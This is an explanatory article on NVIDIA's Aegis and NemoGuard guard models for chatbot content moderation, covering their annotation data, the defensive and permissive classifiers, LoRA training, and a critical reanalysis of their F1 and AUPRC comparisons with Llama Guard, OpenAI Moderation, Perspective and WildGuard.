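# The Aegis guard models of Prasoon Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA

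## How the defensive and permissive classifiers were made

The Aegis guard models are language models that NVIDIA tuned to judge whether the text going into and out of a chatbot is safe. A guard model classifies the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or the reply before the user reads it, and the surrounding software can then block the text, log it or send it to a person. The first two Aegis models date from 2024 and are based on Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta had published a few months earlier. They share their data and training settings but differ in how they treat text that human annotators could not call clearly safe or clearly unsafe. NVIDIA trained the defensive model to classify such text as unsafe and the permissive model to classify it as safe. NemoGuard, a successor built on a newer base model, followed in January 2025.

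Prasoon Varshney co-wrote both papers behind these models. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) lists Shaona Ghosh as main author and credits Varshney with evaluating the performance of the individual models. Erick Galinkin tested jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a safety system), and Christopher Parisien managed the work. The arguments for the design of the defensive and permissive classifiers belong to all four authors. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) lists Ghosh, Varshney and Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar as primary and equal contributors in a team of seven.

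### Why the policy sits in the prompt

Software for catching harmful text existed before guard models. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API. They had replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight separate output heads, each of which scores one category, such as hate or self-harm. Because the categories are part of the network, OpenAI had to add a head, label examples and train again to catch something new, and customers could not add categories at all. OpenAI's current guide lists 13 categories, each with a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag.

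Google's Perspective API, built by its Jigsaw unit for comment sections, also uses a fixed list of categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. A politely worded request for a weapon recipe fits none of them. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) presented the model behind the API in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. It is a single multilingual network that processes characters instead of word pieces. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can rerun the Perspective baseline for Aegis. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discussed what researchers lose with it in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

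In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta tuned Llama 2 7B, a general language model, to take the policy as part of its input. Meta's prompt template contains, in order, the task (checking either the user's messages or the assistant's), a numbered list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and the answer format. Each category has notes on what text should not do and what it can do. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if it writes "unsafe", it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. The first word gives the verdict, so the probability that it is "unsafe" can be used as a score.

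A model tuned this way could easily ignore the list of categories and flag whatever it had learned to classify as unsafe. To prevent that, Inan and colleagues altered the training examples. In some, they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that a model would have to use the list to get both kinds right.

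Meta's own test suggests that swapping the list of categories works but brings only a small gain. On a dataset OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC (a measure of how well scores rank unsafe text above safe text, with 1 as perfect) of 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier. A company with its own policy therefore had some reason to do more than rewrite the prompt, as NVIDIA did. OpenAI used the same design in 2025, when *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* announced open models that interpret a developer's own policy at the moment of use.

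### The dataset and the Needs Caution label

Ghosh and colleagues took only the prompts from a public dataset on harmlessness that the AI company Anthropic had collected from human raters, and generated new replies with Mistral, an open language model. The resulting dataset had 26,541 items in four formats: a bare user prompt, a prompt with system instructions, a prompt with one reply, and a longer conversation. Twelve annotators labelled the items over about three months, producing 86,736 annotations in all and at least three per item. A quality team audited 10 to 15% of each batch. All twelve annotators lived in the United States; four had backgrounds in engineering and eight in creative writing.

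Agreement between annotators was about 74%. If that is the percentage of matching labels, annotators disagreed in roughly one comparison in four. That is a lot of noise for a safety label, and it suggests that unclear cases are common in this material.

The annotators labelled each exchange as a whole. In one printed sample, a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend undetected, the reply goes along with it, and the exchange is labelled as both illegal weapons and criminal planning. This scheme works poorly for refusals, because a harmful question gets the whole exchange labelled unsafe even when the reply is harmless. Ghosh and colleagues labelled prompts and replies separately in the 2025 dataset.

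To build the taxonomy, the list of risks to check, the researchers compared the categories of OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard and kept those that overlapped. They split categories that Meta had merged, separating violence from hate and giving sexual content involving minors its own category. They took profanity and threats from Perspective. They counted 13 critical risk categories, plus nine sparse ones, such as malware and fraud, that came from what annotators wrote in under "Other". The numbered list in the training prompt also has 13 entries, but only twelve are hazards, and the thirteenth is Needs Caution.

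Ghosh and colleagues added that label for cases with too little context to decide. With only two labels, an annotator who cannot tell whether a message is harmful has to pick one, and a cautious annotator picks "unsafe", which later leads to a user being blocked. Ghosh and colleagues called over-defensiveness "a big problem in safety systems" because a quick refusal often makes an assistant less helpful. The annotators used the label 3,461 times, about 13% of all the labels in the published count, compared with 10,085 times for Safe.

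In the training prompt, Needs Caution covers both doubtful cases and text that is toxic, unethical or "against social norms" in general. Some of the 3,461 items may be mildly bad rather than ambiguous, and the two Aegis models disagree about those too.

### Training the pair

The two 2024 classifiers used 11,000 samples because annotation was still under way. Ghosh and colleagues kept Llama Guard's instructions and answer format but replaced Meta's six categories with NVIDIA's taxonomy and guidelines. Each training example consisted of the resulting long prompt, a piece of text and the answer the model should give.

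They did not retrain all seven billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters, a method from Microsoft in which the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small addition to them. In the notation that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, used, a layer that once computed W₀x now computes

W₀x + BAx,

where x is the layer's input, W₀ is the frozen matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The number r, the rank, sets how much the adapter can change. NVIDIA's team chose 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the size of the attention matrices in Llama 2 7B, that means training 131,072 numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or under 1%. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapter adds nothing and the model is exactly Llama Guard.

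Training ran for three epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 1e-6, on one machine with eight V100 graphics processors. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, was half of what Meta had used to make Llama Guard. Such light training seems more likely to have shifted Llama Guard's boundary between safe and unsafe than to have taught the model much about harm.

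Both adapters fit the same frozen base, so an operator could keep a single copy of Meta's Llama Guard in memory and swap one small adapter for the other. Because the adapters depend on Llama Guard, NVIDIA tells users of the classifier in its documentation to get access to Meta's model first.

### One ambiguous sentence, two answers

The annotation guide gives "Off-course you want to hurt me!" (the guide's spelling) as an example of text that deserves the label Needs Caution. From the text alone, it could be a joke between friends, a line from a novel, or a frightened person's message to a chatbot.

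For the defensive model, Ghosh and colleagues mapped the label to unsafe. During training, the model receives the taxonomy and the sentence, and each update raises the probability that its answer begins with "unsafe". For the permissive model, they mapped the label to safe, so training on the same input lowers that probability. A sentence that all annotators had called a threat would get the same target in both runs. After some thousands of examples, the two adapters should differ mainly on text like the sentence above, which the defensive model will tend to flag and the permissive model will tend to allow.

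The published prompt still lists Needs Caution as unsafe category O13 for both models. This suits the defensive model, which can answer "unsafe" and give O13 as the reason. Software could then treat O13 more leniently than the other categories, and Varshney and colleagues described the tuned models as able to return a cautionary label instead of blocking content outright. The prompt is awkward for the permissive model, which is trained to answer "safe" for Needs Caution text even though the prompt lists that category as unsafe.

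NVIDIA's team offered both versions because a filter's mistakes have different consequences for different operators. A children's tutoring app can block a joke without much harm, but a writing tool becomes useless if its filter blocks every menacing line of dialogue. The frightened person in the example may especially need an answer. No single reading of ambiguous text suits all these cases, so the team left the choice to the operator.

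Operators clearly need both stricter and more lenient filters, but it is less obvious that this takes two trained models. Llama Guard produces a score, so an operator who wants a stricter filter can flag everything above 0.3 instead of 0.5 without training anything. Separate adapters are useful only if ambiguous text is not concentrated in the middle of the scale, so that moving the threshold to catch it would also flag a lot of other text. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare the two adapters with a moved threshold.

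They also used the pair in an ensemble that learns which guard model to trust. The third member was the defensive version of a tuned 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Every model starts with a weight of 1. For each new text, the system picks one model at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its verdict. An overseer then supplies the correct answer, and the system multiplies each model's weight by exp(−0.05 × loss). The overseer would ideally be a company's compliance staff, but in the experiment it was GPT-4. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct verdict as 0, one error reduces a weight from 1 to 0.951, and twenty errors reduce it to exp(−1), or 0.368. If the other two models had made no errors, the one with twenty would still be picked about 16% of the time, down from a third. When the defensive and permissive models disagree, only one of them loses weight,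 so the weights gradually shift toward the model that better matches the overseer's tolerance. Because the weights change slowly, the system can keep using a model that has begun to fail. The researchers also tried a version with random perturbations to the weights. Because constant feedback is expensive, they proposed short periods of feedback between long periods in which the best model works alone.

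### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Four measures recur in the evidence on these models. Suppose a guard model scores ten messages, four of them truly unsafe, and suppose that in order from the highest score to the lowest the unsafe ones come first, second, fourth and eighth. The operator flags the top five. Three of those five are unsafe, so precision, the share of flagged messages that deserve it, is 3/5 or 0.60. Recall, the share of unsafe messages that the model catches, is 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

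F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing. All three figures change when the operator moves the threshold, although the scores themselves stay the same:

| Messages flagged | Unsafe among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
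| Top 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. A common way to compute it is to take the precision at the rank of each unsafe message and average the results. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, which average 0.81. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of roughly the share of unsafe messages, here 0.4, so the same AUPRC means less on a dataset where most items are unsafe. Inan and colleagues preferred the measure because it leaves the choice of threshold to the user. However, it requires a score for every item, so it can't be computed for systems that return only a verdict.

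The defensive and permissive Aegis models differ in where they draw the line between safe and unsafe messages, which can change F1 without changing AUPRC. If this were their only difference, they would rank messages identically and have the same AUPRC but different F1 scores.

Results from a later guard model suggest how large that gap can be. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced a model with a third answer, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining. On the prompts of the first Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled by other researchers, loose mode scored higher, at 0.828 compared with 0.689 for strict mode.

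## The developers' comparison with Llama Guard, OpenAI Moderation and Perspective

In April 2024, Ghosh and colleagues published scores for both adapters on the 1,680 texts of the OpenAI Moderation set, the user prompts of ToxicChat, and the 1,199-item test portion of NVIDIA's own dataset.

| Model | F1: NVIDIA set | F1: OpenAI set | F1: ToxicChat | AUPRC: NVIDIA set | AUPRC: OpenAI set | AUPRC: ToxicChat |
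|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis defensive | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.941 | 0.844 | 0.699 |
| Aegis permissive | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.941 | 0.847 | 0.703 |
| Llama Guard | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.930 | 0.845 | 0.664 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.34 | – | – | 0.895 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.24 | – | – | 0.860 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

NVIDIA's team copied the OpenAI Moderation and Perspective scores on the two outside datasets from the Llama Guard paper. Inan and colleagues reported only AUPRC in that paper, so the F1 cells for those scores are empty. NVIDIA's team ran both APIs on its own dataset and reran Llama Guard on all three. Llama Guard's prompt contained Meta's default categories, while the Aegis models' prompt contained NVIDIA's categories and guidelines.

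The rows for the OpenAI and Perspective APIs are now out of date. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a GPT-4o-based replacement that also detects advice on wrongdoing, and OpenAI has since marked its older text model as deprecated. Perspective closes at the end of December 2026.

### Ranking barely changed, but the threshold did

On NVIDIA's test set, tuning Llama Guard raised AUPRC only from 0.930 to 0.941, but it raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.85 for the defensive model and to 0.76 for the permissive one. The high AUPRC before tuning means Llama Guard already ranked most unsafe items above most safe ones, so tuning mainly changed where in that ranking the model switches from "unsafe" to "safe".

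The original cutoff was far too high for this data. If nearly all of Llama Guard's flags were correct, its F1 of 0.62 means a recall of about 0.45, so it missed more than half of the unsafe items. On the same assumption, OpenAI's API caught about a fifth of them and Perspective about a seventh. Inan and colleagues had seen the same pattern on Meta's own prompts with a cutoff of 0.5. The OpenAI API's flags were correct 87% of the time, but it caught only 25% of the unsafe prompts. Perspective's figures were 82% and 22%.

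It is possible to work out how much a different threshold would have helped, because a model can't have a high AUPRC unless some threshold gives it a decent F1. Suppose that no threshold gave Llama Guard an F1 above some value F. Rearranging the formula for F1 shows that its precision at recall r could then be at most

F × r / (2r − F)

wherever that is below 1. For F = 0.80, the area under this ceiling is 0.930, which is Llama Guard's AUPRC. So the original model must have had an F1 of about 0.80 or more at some threshold. Moving the threshold would have brought at least 0.18 of the defensive model's gain of 0.23, and it would have put Llama Guard ahead of the permissive model's published score. The same calculation gives at least 0.75 for OpenAI's API and 0.71 for Perspective, compared with the 0.34 and 0.24 in the table.

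An operator would need labelled examples to find the right threshold, but far fewer than the 11,000 used to train the adapters. The Aegis models might also have done better at other thresholds. Ghosh and colleagues published one F1 per model and test set, so the table compares models trained on NVIDIA's policy with Llama Guard and the APIs at settings nobody had adjusted for that policy. OpenAI now tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

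The defensive and permissive adapters have the same AUPRC on NVIDIA's set and differ by only 0.003 and 0.004 on the other two. An operator could therefore probably have got most of the difference between the two models by training one adapter and moving its threshold. The scores don't prove that the adapters differ only in their thresholds, since two different rankings can have the same AUPRC.

### The score for flagging everything

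The F1 scores on NVIDIA's set look less impressive next to a filter that flags every message. Such a filter has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply the unsafe share of the data, p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

NVIDIA's test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 labelled Needs Caution. If Needs Caution counts as unsafe, the unsafe share is 787/1,199, or 0.66, and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.79. If it counts as safe, the unsafe share is 0.53 and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.70.

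Ghosh and colleagues did not say how they counted the 148 ambiguous items when they scored the models, and the choice matters a good deal:

| How the 148 items count | Flag everything | Defensive (0.85) | Permissive (0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe for both models | 0.79 | 0.06 above | 0.03 below |
| Safe for both models | 0.70 | 0.15 above | 0.06 above |
| As in each model's training | 0.79 and 0.70 | 0.06 above | 0.06 above |

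In the last case, the two models would have been scored against different sets of correct answers, so their F1 scores could not be compared.

The scores are evidence that Needs Caution counted as unsafe. A perfect permissive model would flag the 639 unsafe items and none of the 148 marked Needs Caution. If the answer key called those 148 unsafe, this model's F1 would be 0.90 and a perfect defensive model's would be 1. If the key called them safe, the two scores would swap. The defensive model actually scored 0.09 higher, which is about the gap expected if the key called them unsafe. The team also counted an answer of Needs Caution as a catch in its small jailbreak test, where attacks succeeded less often against the tuned Llama Guard than against the original. If Needs Caution did count as unsafe in the main comparison, the permissive model's F1 of 0.76 is slightly worse than the score for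 flagging every item.

The permissive model can still be useful. F1 does not count the safe messages that a filter correctly lets through, and a filter that blocks everything lets none through. The permissive model's AUPRC of 0.941 is also far above the 0.66 that random scoring would give under the same answer key. F1 is a problem here because most of the test set is unsafe, so a model can score well by flagging freely.

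NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model may be an example of this. Before any safety tuning, with only the names of NVIDIA's categories in its prompt, it had an F1 of 0.83 on the NVIDIA set, higher than the permissive model's, but only 0.59 on the OpenAI set and 0.47 on ToxicChat. Tuning raised these scores to 0.89, 0.71 and 0.66, which gave it the best F1 on NVIDIA's set but not on the other two.

### What extra caution costs on other data

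On the OpenAI set, the defensive model's F1 was 0.68, well below the permissive model's 0.77 and Llama Guard's 0.76. The AUPRCs of all three were between 0.844 and 0.847, so the defensive model ranked the texts about as well as the others. Its F1 was lower because its cutoff between safe and unsafe didn't match OpenAI's policy.

To see how a stricter line can lower F1 this much, suppose a dataset has 100 unsafe texts. A model that catches 80 of them and raises 30 false alarms has an F1 of 0.76. A stricter model that catches 88 and raises 71 false alarms has an F1 of 0.68. It stops eight more harmful texts but also blocks 41 more harmless ones.

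Ghosh and colleagues noted that the OpenAI set has many borderline texts, which the tuned models can mark as Needs Caution. An operator who blocks everything the model labels unsafe would still block these texts.

The permissive model also did better than the defensive one on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.64, and both beat Llama Guard's 0.58. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA. In 1,000 such prompts, about 70 would be toxic, and a filter that wrongly flagged 10% of the 930 harmless ones would raise 93 false alarms, more than the number of toxic prompts it could catch. Most chatbots probably receive traffic more like ToxicChat than like NVIDIA's test set, so the defensive model's lead on NVIDIA's set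 is a poor guide to which adapter an ordinary operator should choose.

### A test without safe prompts

NVIDIA's team also used a set of 100 handwritten prompts that nearly every chatbot should refuse. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote the set, *SimpleSafetyTests*, to test chatbots, with 20 prompts for each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. A guard model passes if it marks each prompt as unsafe.

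The defensive model flagged all 100 prompts and the permissive model flagged 98. Llama Guard got 87%, and NVIDIA's table lists Perspective at 72% and GPT-4 at 89%. The Perspective and GPT-4 figures come from a different task, in which each filter classified 3,000 chatbot replies that Vidgen and colleagues had collected in response to their prompts. The percentages are the share of replies classified correctly. Since 2,392 of the replies were safe, a filter that never flagged anything would have been right 80% of the time, more often than Perspective, which recognised only 18% of the unsafe replies.

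Vidgen and colleagues also ran the filters on the prompts alone, which is closer to what NVIDIA did:

| Model | Accuracy in NVIDIA's table | Prompts flagged in the SimpleSafetyTests paper |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 72% | 34 of 100 |
| Llama Guard | 87% | 66 of 100 |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 100 of 100 |
| Aegis permissive | 98% | – |
| Aegis defensive | 100% | – |

On this count, the Aegis models beat Perspective by much more than in NVIDIA's table, but they do not beat GPT-4. The two teams also got different results for Llama Guard, 87 and 66, and neither paper explains the gap. The difference in setup evidently changed Llama Guard's score by more than the 13 points that separate it from the defensive model in NVIDIA's table.

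Because every prompt is unsafe, the test can't reveal false alarms, and a program that always printed "unsafe" would also score 100%. Vidgen and colleagues warned about this when they reported the results on prompts alone. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already published a set that can reveal false alarms, *XSTest*, with 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones in wording or topic, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. NVIDIA's 2024 comparison did not include it. The defensive model's perfect score is good evidence that it recognises blatant requests, but little evidence that an operator should prefer it to the permissive model, which missed two.

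### Whose policy counts

The largest F1 gains came on the test set labeled under NVIDIA's own policy. That policy counts swearing as unsafe even when it has no target, and it restricts personal details such as names and phone numbers. The printed version also lists discussing the arguments for and against gun ownership among the things that text should not do. Llama Guard was prompted with Meta's six categories, which don't include profanity or privacy, so it could follow its instructions perfectly and still be marked wrong for letting such text through. OpenAI's API has no profanity category either, and Perspective has none for weapons or drugs.

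This problem affects the whole field. Inan and colleagues wrote that the lack of a standard taxonomy makes models hard to compare, and their own results show an advantage for systems tested on their developers' data. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's API and 0.728 for Perspective. OpenAI's API had the highest AUPRC of the five systems on OpenAI's set. Llama Guard may have had some advantage on NVIDIA's set, since Meta had also taken its training prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

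Ghosh and colleagues answered the concern with their results on the OpenAI set and ToxicChat, which they had not trained on. They wrote that their models still beat the base models on all three sets in either AUPRC or F1. The claim holds for the permissive model, though it led Llama Guard on the OpenAI set by only 0.002 in AUPRC and 0.01 in F1. But the defensive model scored lower than Llama Guard on that set in both measures, contrary to the claim.

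ToxicChat is the best test of the three because none of the companies being compared wrote its labels. Both adapters did better on it than Llama Guard, and the permissive one raised AUPRC by 0.039. This is the strongest result in the 2024 comparison because AUPRC measures ranking, so a new threshold could not have produced the gain. However, NVIDIA's team measured Llama Guard's AUPRC on ToxicChat at 0.664, while Inan and colleagues at Meta had reported 0.626. That difference of 0.038 is almost as large as the gain from tuning. The prompt may explain part of the difference, since Meta's team used ToxicChat's categories and NVIDIA's team used Meta's defaults.

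The prompt could also account for part of the Aegis models' advantage, because they differ from Llama Guard in both their weights and the categories in their prompts. NVIDIA's team would have had to run the original Llama Guard with NVIDIA's categories to separate the two effects, and they published no such result.

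## What changed in NemoGuard, and what the ablation experiments show

For the second generation, NVIDIA's team changed both the starting model and the training data. The team had built the 2024 pair from Llama Guard, which Meta had already tuned to classify text. It built the 2025 models, which Ghosh and colleagues called AegisGuard, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model, and used NVIDIA's examples to train them for the task. The team also ran ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient and train again, to see which changes mattered.

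### Labels for replies

The Aegis 2.0 dataset has 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with a reply. The prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data and three other collections, including a set of jailbreaks that real users had tried. Mistral-7B-v0.1 generated most of the replies. It complies with many harmful requests, so the data had few refusals. The team therefore prompted Google's Gemma-2-27B to generate 5,200 refusals. Some simply declined, while others offered different help or explained the danger.

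The taxonomy has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones drawn from annotators' write-in notes. Ghosh and colleagues wanted data that companies could use in products. Commercial use of the training data for WildGuard, a competing guard model, is restricted because GPT-4 generated 85% of it.

People labelled 29,048 of the samples. The paper reports 86,736 annotations in total, with at least three per sample, but that would require at least 87,144. The reported total is the same as for the smaller 2024 dataset, so it is probably left over from the earlier work.

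The annotators still gave each exchange a single label, because the team did not want to make annotation too cumbersome. A guard model trained on these labels would learn to flag harmless refusals, so the team later derived separate labels for the prompt and the reply. When an exchange was safe, the team labeled both as safe.

The team always gave the prompt the label of the whole exchange because they reasoned that a prompt that draws out a harmful reply is itself a risk. This may have mislabelled some innocent questions as unsafe when Mistral gave a harmful reply. Three language models, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B, voted on the replies in unsafe exchanges. Each returned a verdict and a list of violated categories. Two matching verdicts settled the label, and the team merged the three lists.

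Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that the voting models may have passed on biases about gender, race or culture, and that the annotators' views may make the guard model over-defensive. Other limitations they listed are that the data is mostly English, that all the ordinary replies came from Mistral, and that there are too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors.

### One call for the prompt and the reply

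The team again trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16, with alpha, a scaling factor, set to 32. LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by alpha divided by rank, so these settings double what the adapter adds to each layer. The learning rate was 1e-4, a hundred times the 2024 value. An epoch took about 15 minutes on eight A100 processors, so a full run of three or four epochs took about an hour at most.

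NemoGuard rates both the user's prompt and the reply in one call, whereas Llama Guard needs a separate call for each. The input to NemoGuard contains the task, a list of 23 category names, the conversation and the output format.

NVIDIA's model card, which lists Varshney as its author, has an example. A user has found a picture of a woman's house in Beverly Hills and asks how to work out the address from it. The reply begins by saying that this is impossible, then recommends comparing Street View images with houses on a property site. NemoGuard returns:

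`{"User Safety": "unsafe", "Response Safety": "unsafe", "Safety Categories": "PII/Privacy"}`

PII stands for personally identifiable information. The reply starts like a refusal but goes on to help, so a filter that checked only its opening words would let it through. NemoGuard omits the second field when there is no reply to check, and the third when everything is safe. The two verdicts share one list of categories, so if the list has two entries, the surrounding software can't determine which categories the user violated and which the chatbot violated.

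Ghosh and colleagues reported category accuracy of up to 94%, but they counted related categories as correct. For example, they accepted "Profanity" for a text that OpenAI had labelled as hate.

### What happened to the defensive model

NVIDIA's team trained only a permissive AegisGuard and left the defensive one for future work. They still saw a use for both, writing that users of a gaming assistant would tolerate more dark humour than business users would.

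Of the 29,048 human-labelled items, the majority label was unsafe for 15,012, safe for 10,196 and Needs Caution for 3,840. The share of unsafe items is therefore 52% if Needs Caution counts as safe and 65% if it counts as unsafe.

A defensive AegisGuard would probably have been stricter about other text too. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the share of safe examples in training made a guard model pass borderline texts that it had flagged before. Qwen's team used this effect to train a strict model and a loose one on different mixes of the same data. The texts on which the two disagreed became the training examples for Qwen3Guard's "controversial" answer, which gives operators the choice that NVIDIA dropped in 2025.

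NemoGuard's prompt does not show the change. It still lists Needs Caution among the unsafe categories, now as S13, as the permissive model's prompt did in 2024. An operator who reads it would therefore expect the model to flag ambiguous text. The model card does not mention how training treated the label. It describes the taxonomy as 23 unsafe categories plus Safe and Needs Caution, although the 23 names in the prompt already include Needs Caution.

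If NVIDIA trained NemoGuard as the paper describes, deleting S13 from the prompt would probably change little, because the model has already learned to pass text in that category. It is less clear whether an operator could make the model stricter by describing S13 in more detail. All three prompt formats in the paper include the category, and the team did not test its effect separately.

### Scores on outside tests

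Ghosh and colleagues scored the models on prompts from the OpenAI Moderation set, prompts and replies from WildGuard's test set, and replies to XSTest prompts. The strongest competitor was WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model from Han, Rao and colleagues' *WildGuard* (2024). The table shows F1 scores, their published average, and the actual mean of the four columns.

| Model | OpenAI prompts | WildGuard prompts | WildGuard replies | XSTest replies | Published average | Actual mean |
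|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| AegisGuard with topic-following data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| AegisGuard | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.764 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 0.706 | 0.806 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.789 | 0.121 | 0.214 | 0.558 | 0.385 | 0.421 |

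The published averages for Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's API are lower than the averages of the scores in their columns. The difference matters for Llama Guard 3, because using the recalculated average reduces AegisGuard's lead over it from 0.044 to 0.018. Llama Guard 3 also scored better than plain AegisGuard on two of the four tests. AegisGuard still surpasses Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, on average, as claimed, but by a small margin.

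WildGuard has a home advantage on three of the four tests, and OpenAI's API has one on the OpenAI set. On the OpenAI set, where WildGuard has no such advantage, both versions of AegisGuard clearly beat it. On NVIDIA's own test set, AegisGuard had an F1 of 0.868 for prompts and 0.866 for replies, compared with 0.819 and 0.835 for WildGuard.

The untuned Llama 3.1 is a control that the 2024 comparison lacked. It received NVIDIA's full list of category names but no safety training from NVIDIA, so the gap between it and AegisGuard comes from tuning. On WildGuard's prompts, tuning raised F1 by only 0.015, and the untuned chat model already beat Llama Guard 3. Tuning helped more with replies, raising F1 by 0.110 on WildGuard's and 0.090 on XSTest's. We can't tell from F1 alone how much of the gain came from better ranking and how much from a different threshold.

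### What each ingredient added

The team trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The rows below add one ingredient at a time.

| Training setup | OpenAI prompts | WildGuard prompts | WildGuard replies | XSTest replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-exchange labels for replies | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.653 |
| Voted reply labels, core categories | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.789 | 0.787 |
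| With finer categories | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.771 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| With refusals | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| With topic-following data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

The vote on reply labels accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, training on the wrong labels made the model worse on replies than untuned Llama 3.1. Scores on prompts hardly changed, as expected, because the vote affects only reply labels. Ghosh and colleagues described the setup without the vote inconsistently. One table places it under the version with core categories, but the caption of another implies the full list, so the vote added either 0.134 or 0.150 to the average.

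Adding the nine finer category names to the core list raised the average score by 0.016. The team attributes this gain to the many cases in WildGuard's test of phishing, malware and unauthorized advice, which the core list does not name. But the advantage disappeared once they added refusals to the training data, when the core list averaged 0.813 and the full list 0.808. The full list still lets the model give a more specific reason for blocking something.

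A third format, with a full description of what each core category forbids and allows, averaged 0.812 with refusals. The three formats were about equally accurate, but the descriptions lengthened each training epoch from 12 minutes to an hour. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 had already learned much of what a word like "violence" covers.

With the full list of categories, the synthetic refusals raised the average by only 0.005. Most of the benefit was on XSTest, where they raised F1 by 0.036 with the full list and by 0.097 with the core list. On NVIDIA's own test set, they lowered F1 for replies from 0.876 to 0.866. According to NVIDIA's API documentation, that set contains none of the synthetic refusals, so recognising them could not raise the model's score.

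The topic-following data comes from earlier NVIDIA work on keeping chatbots to their task. Each of its 1,080 dialogues starts with instructions, such as to help a customer close a bank account. Some user turns stray from the task, perhaps to ask about trends in digital payments, and the model has to recognise them. A guard model given a new policy has a similar job, since it also has to read unfamiliar rules and decide whether a message breaks them.

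To test this, the team wrote four new categories and added them to the prompt only when they used the model:

| New category | AegisGuard | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Prompts for explicit or gory images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

F1 rose for all four, but the topic-following data may not explain the whole gain. The team trained this version with full category descriptions, because those look most like the instructions in the dialogues, while the plain AegisGuard's default format has only category names. The new categories also came with full descriptions, so part of the gain may come from training on that format. The advice categories were not entirely new to the plain model, since its list included "Unauthorized Advice".

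In further tests on image prompts, the topic-following data lowered F1 from 0.902 to 0.844 on an internal set of 1,860 prompts but raised it from 0.318 to 0.613 on a public set of prompts that tend to produce nudity.

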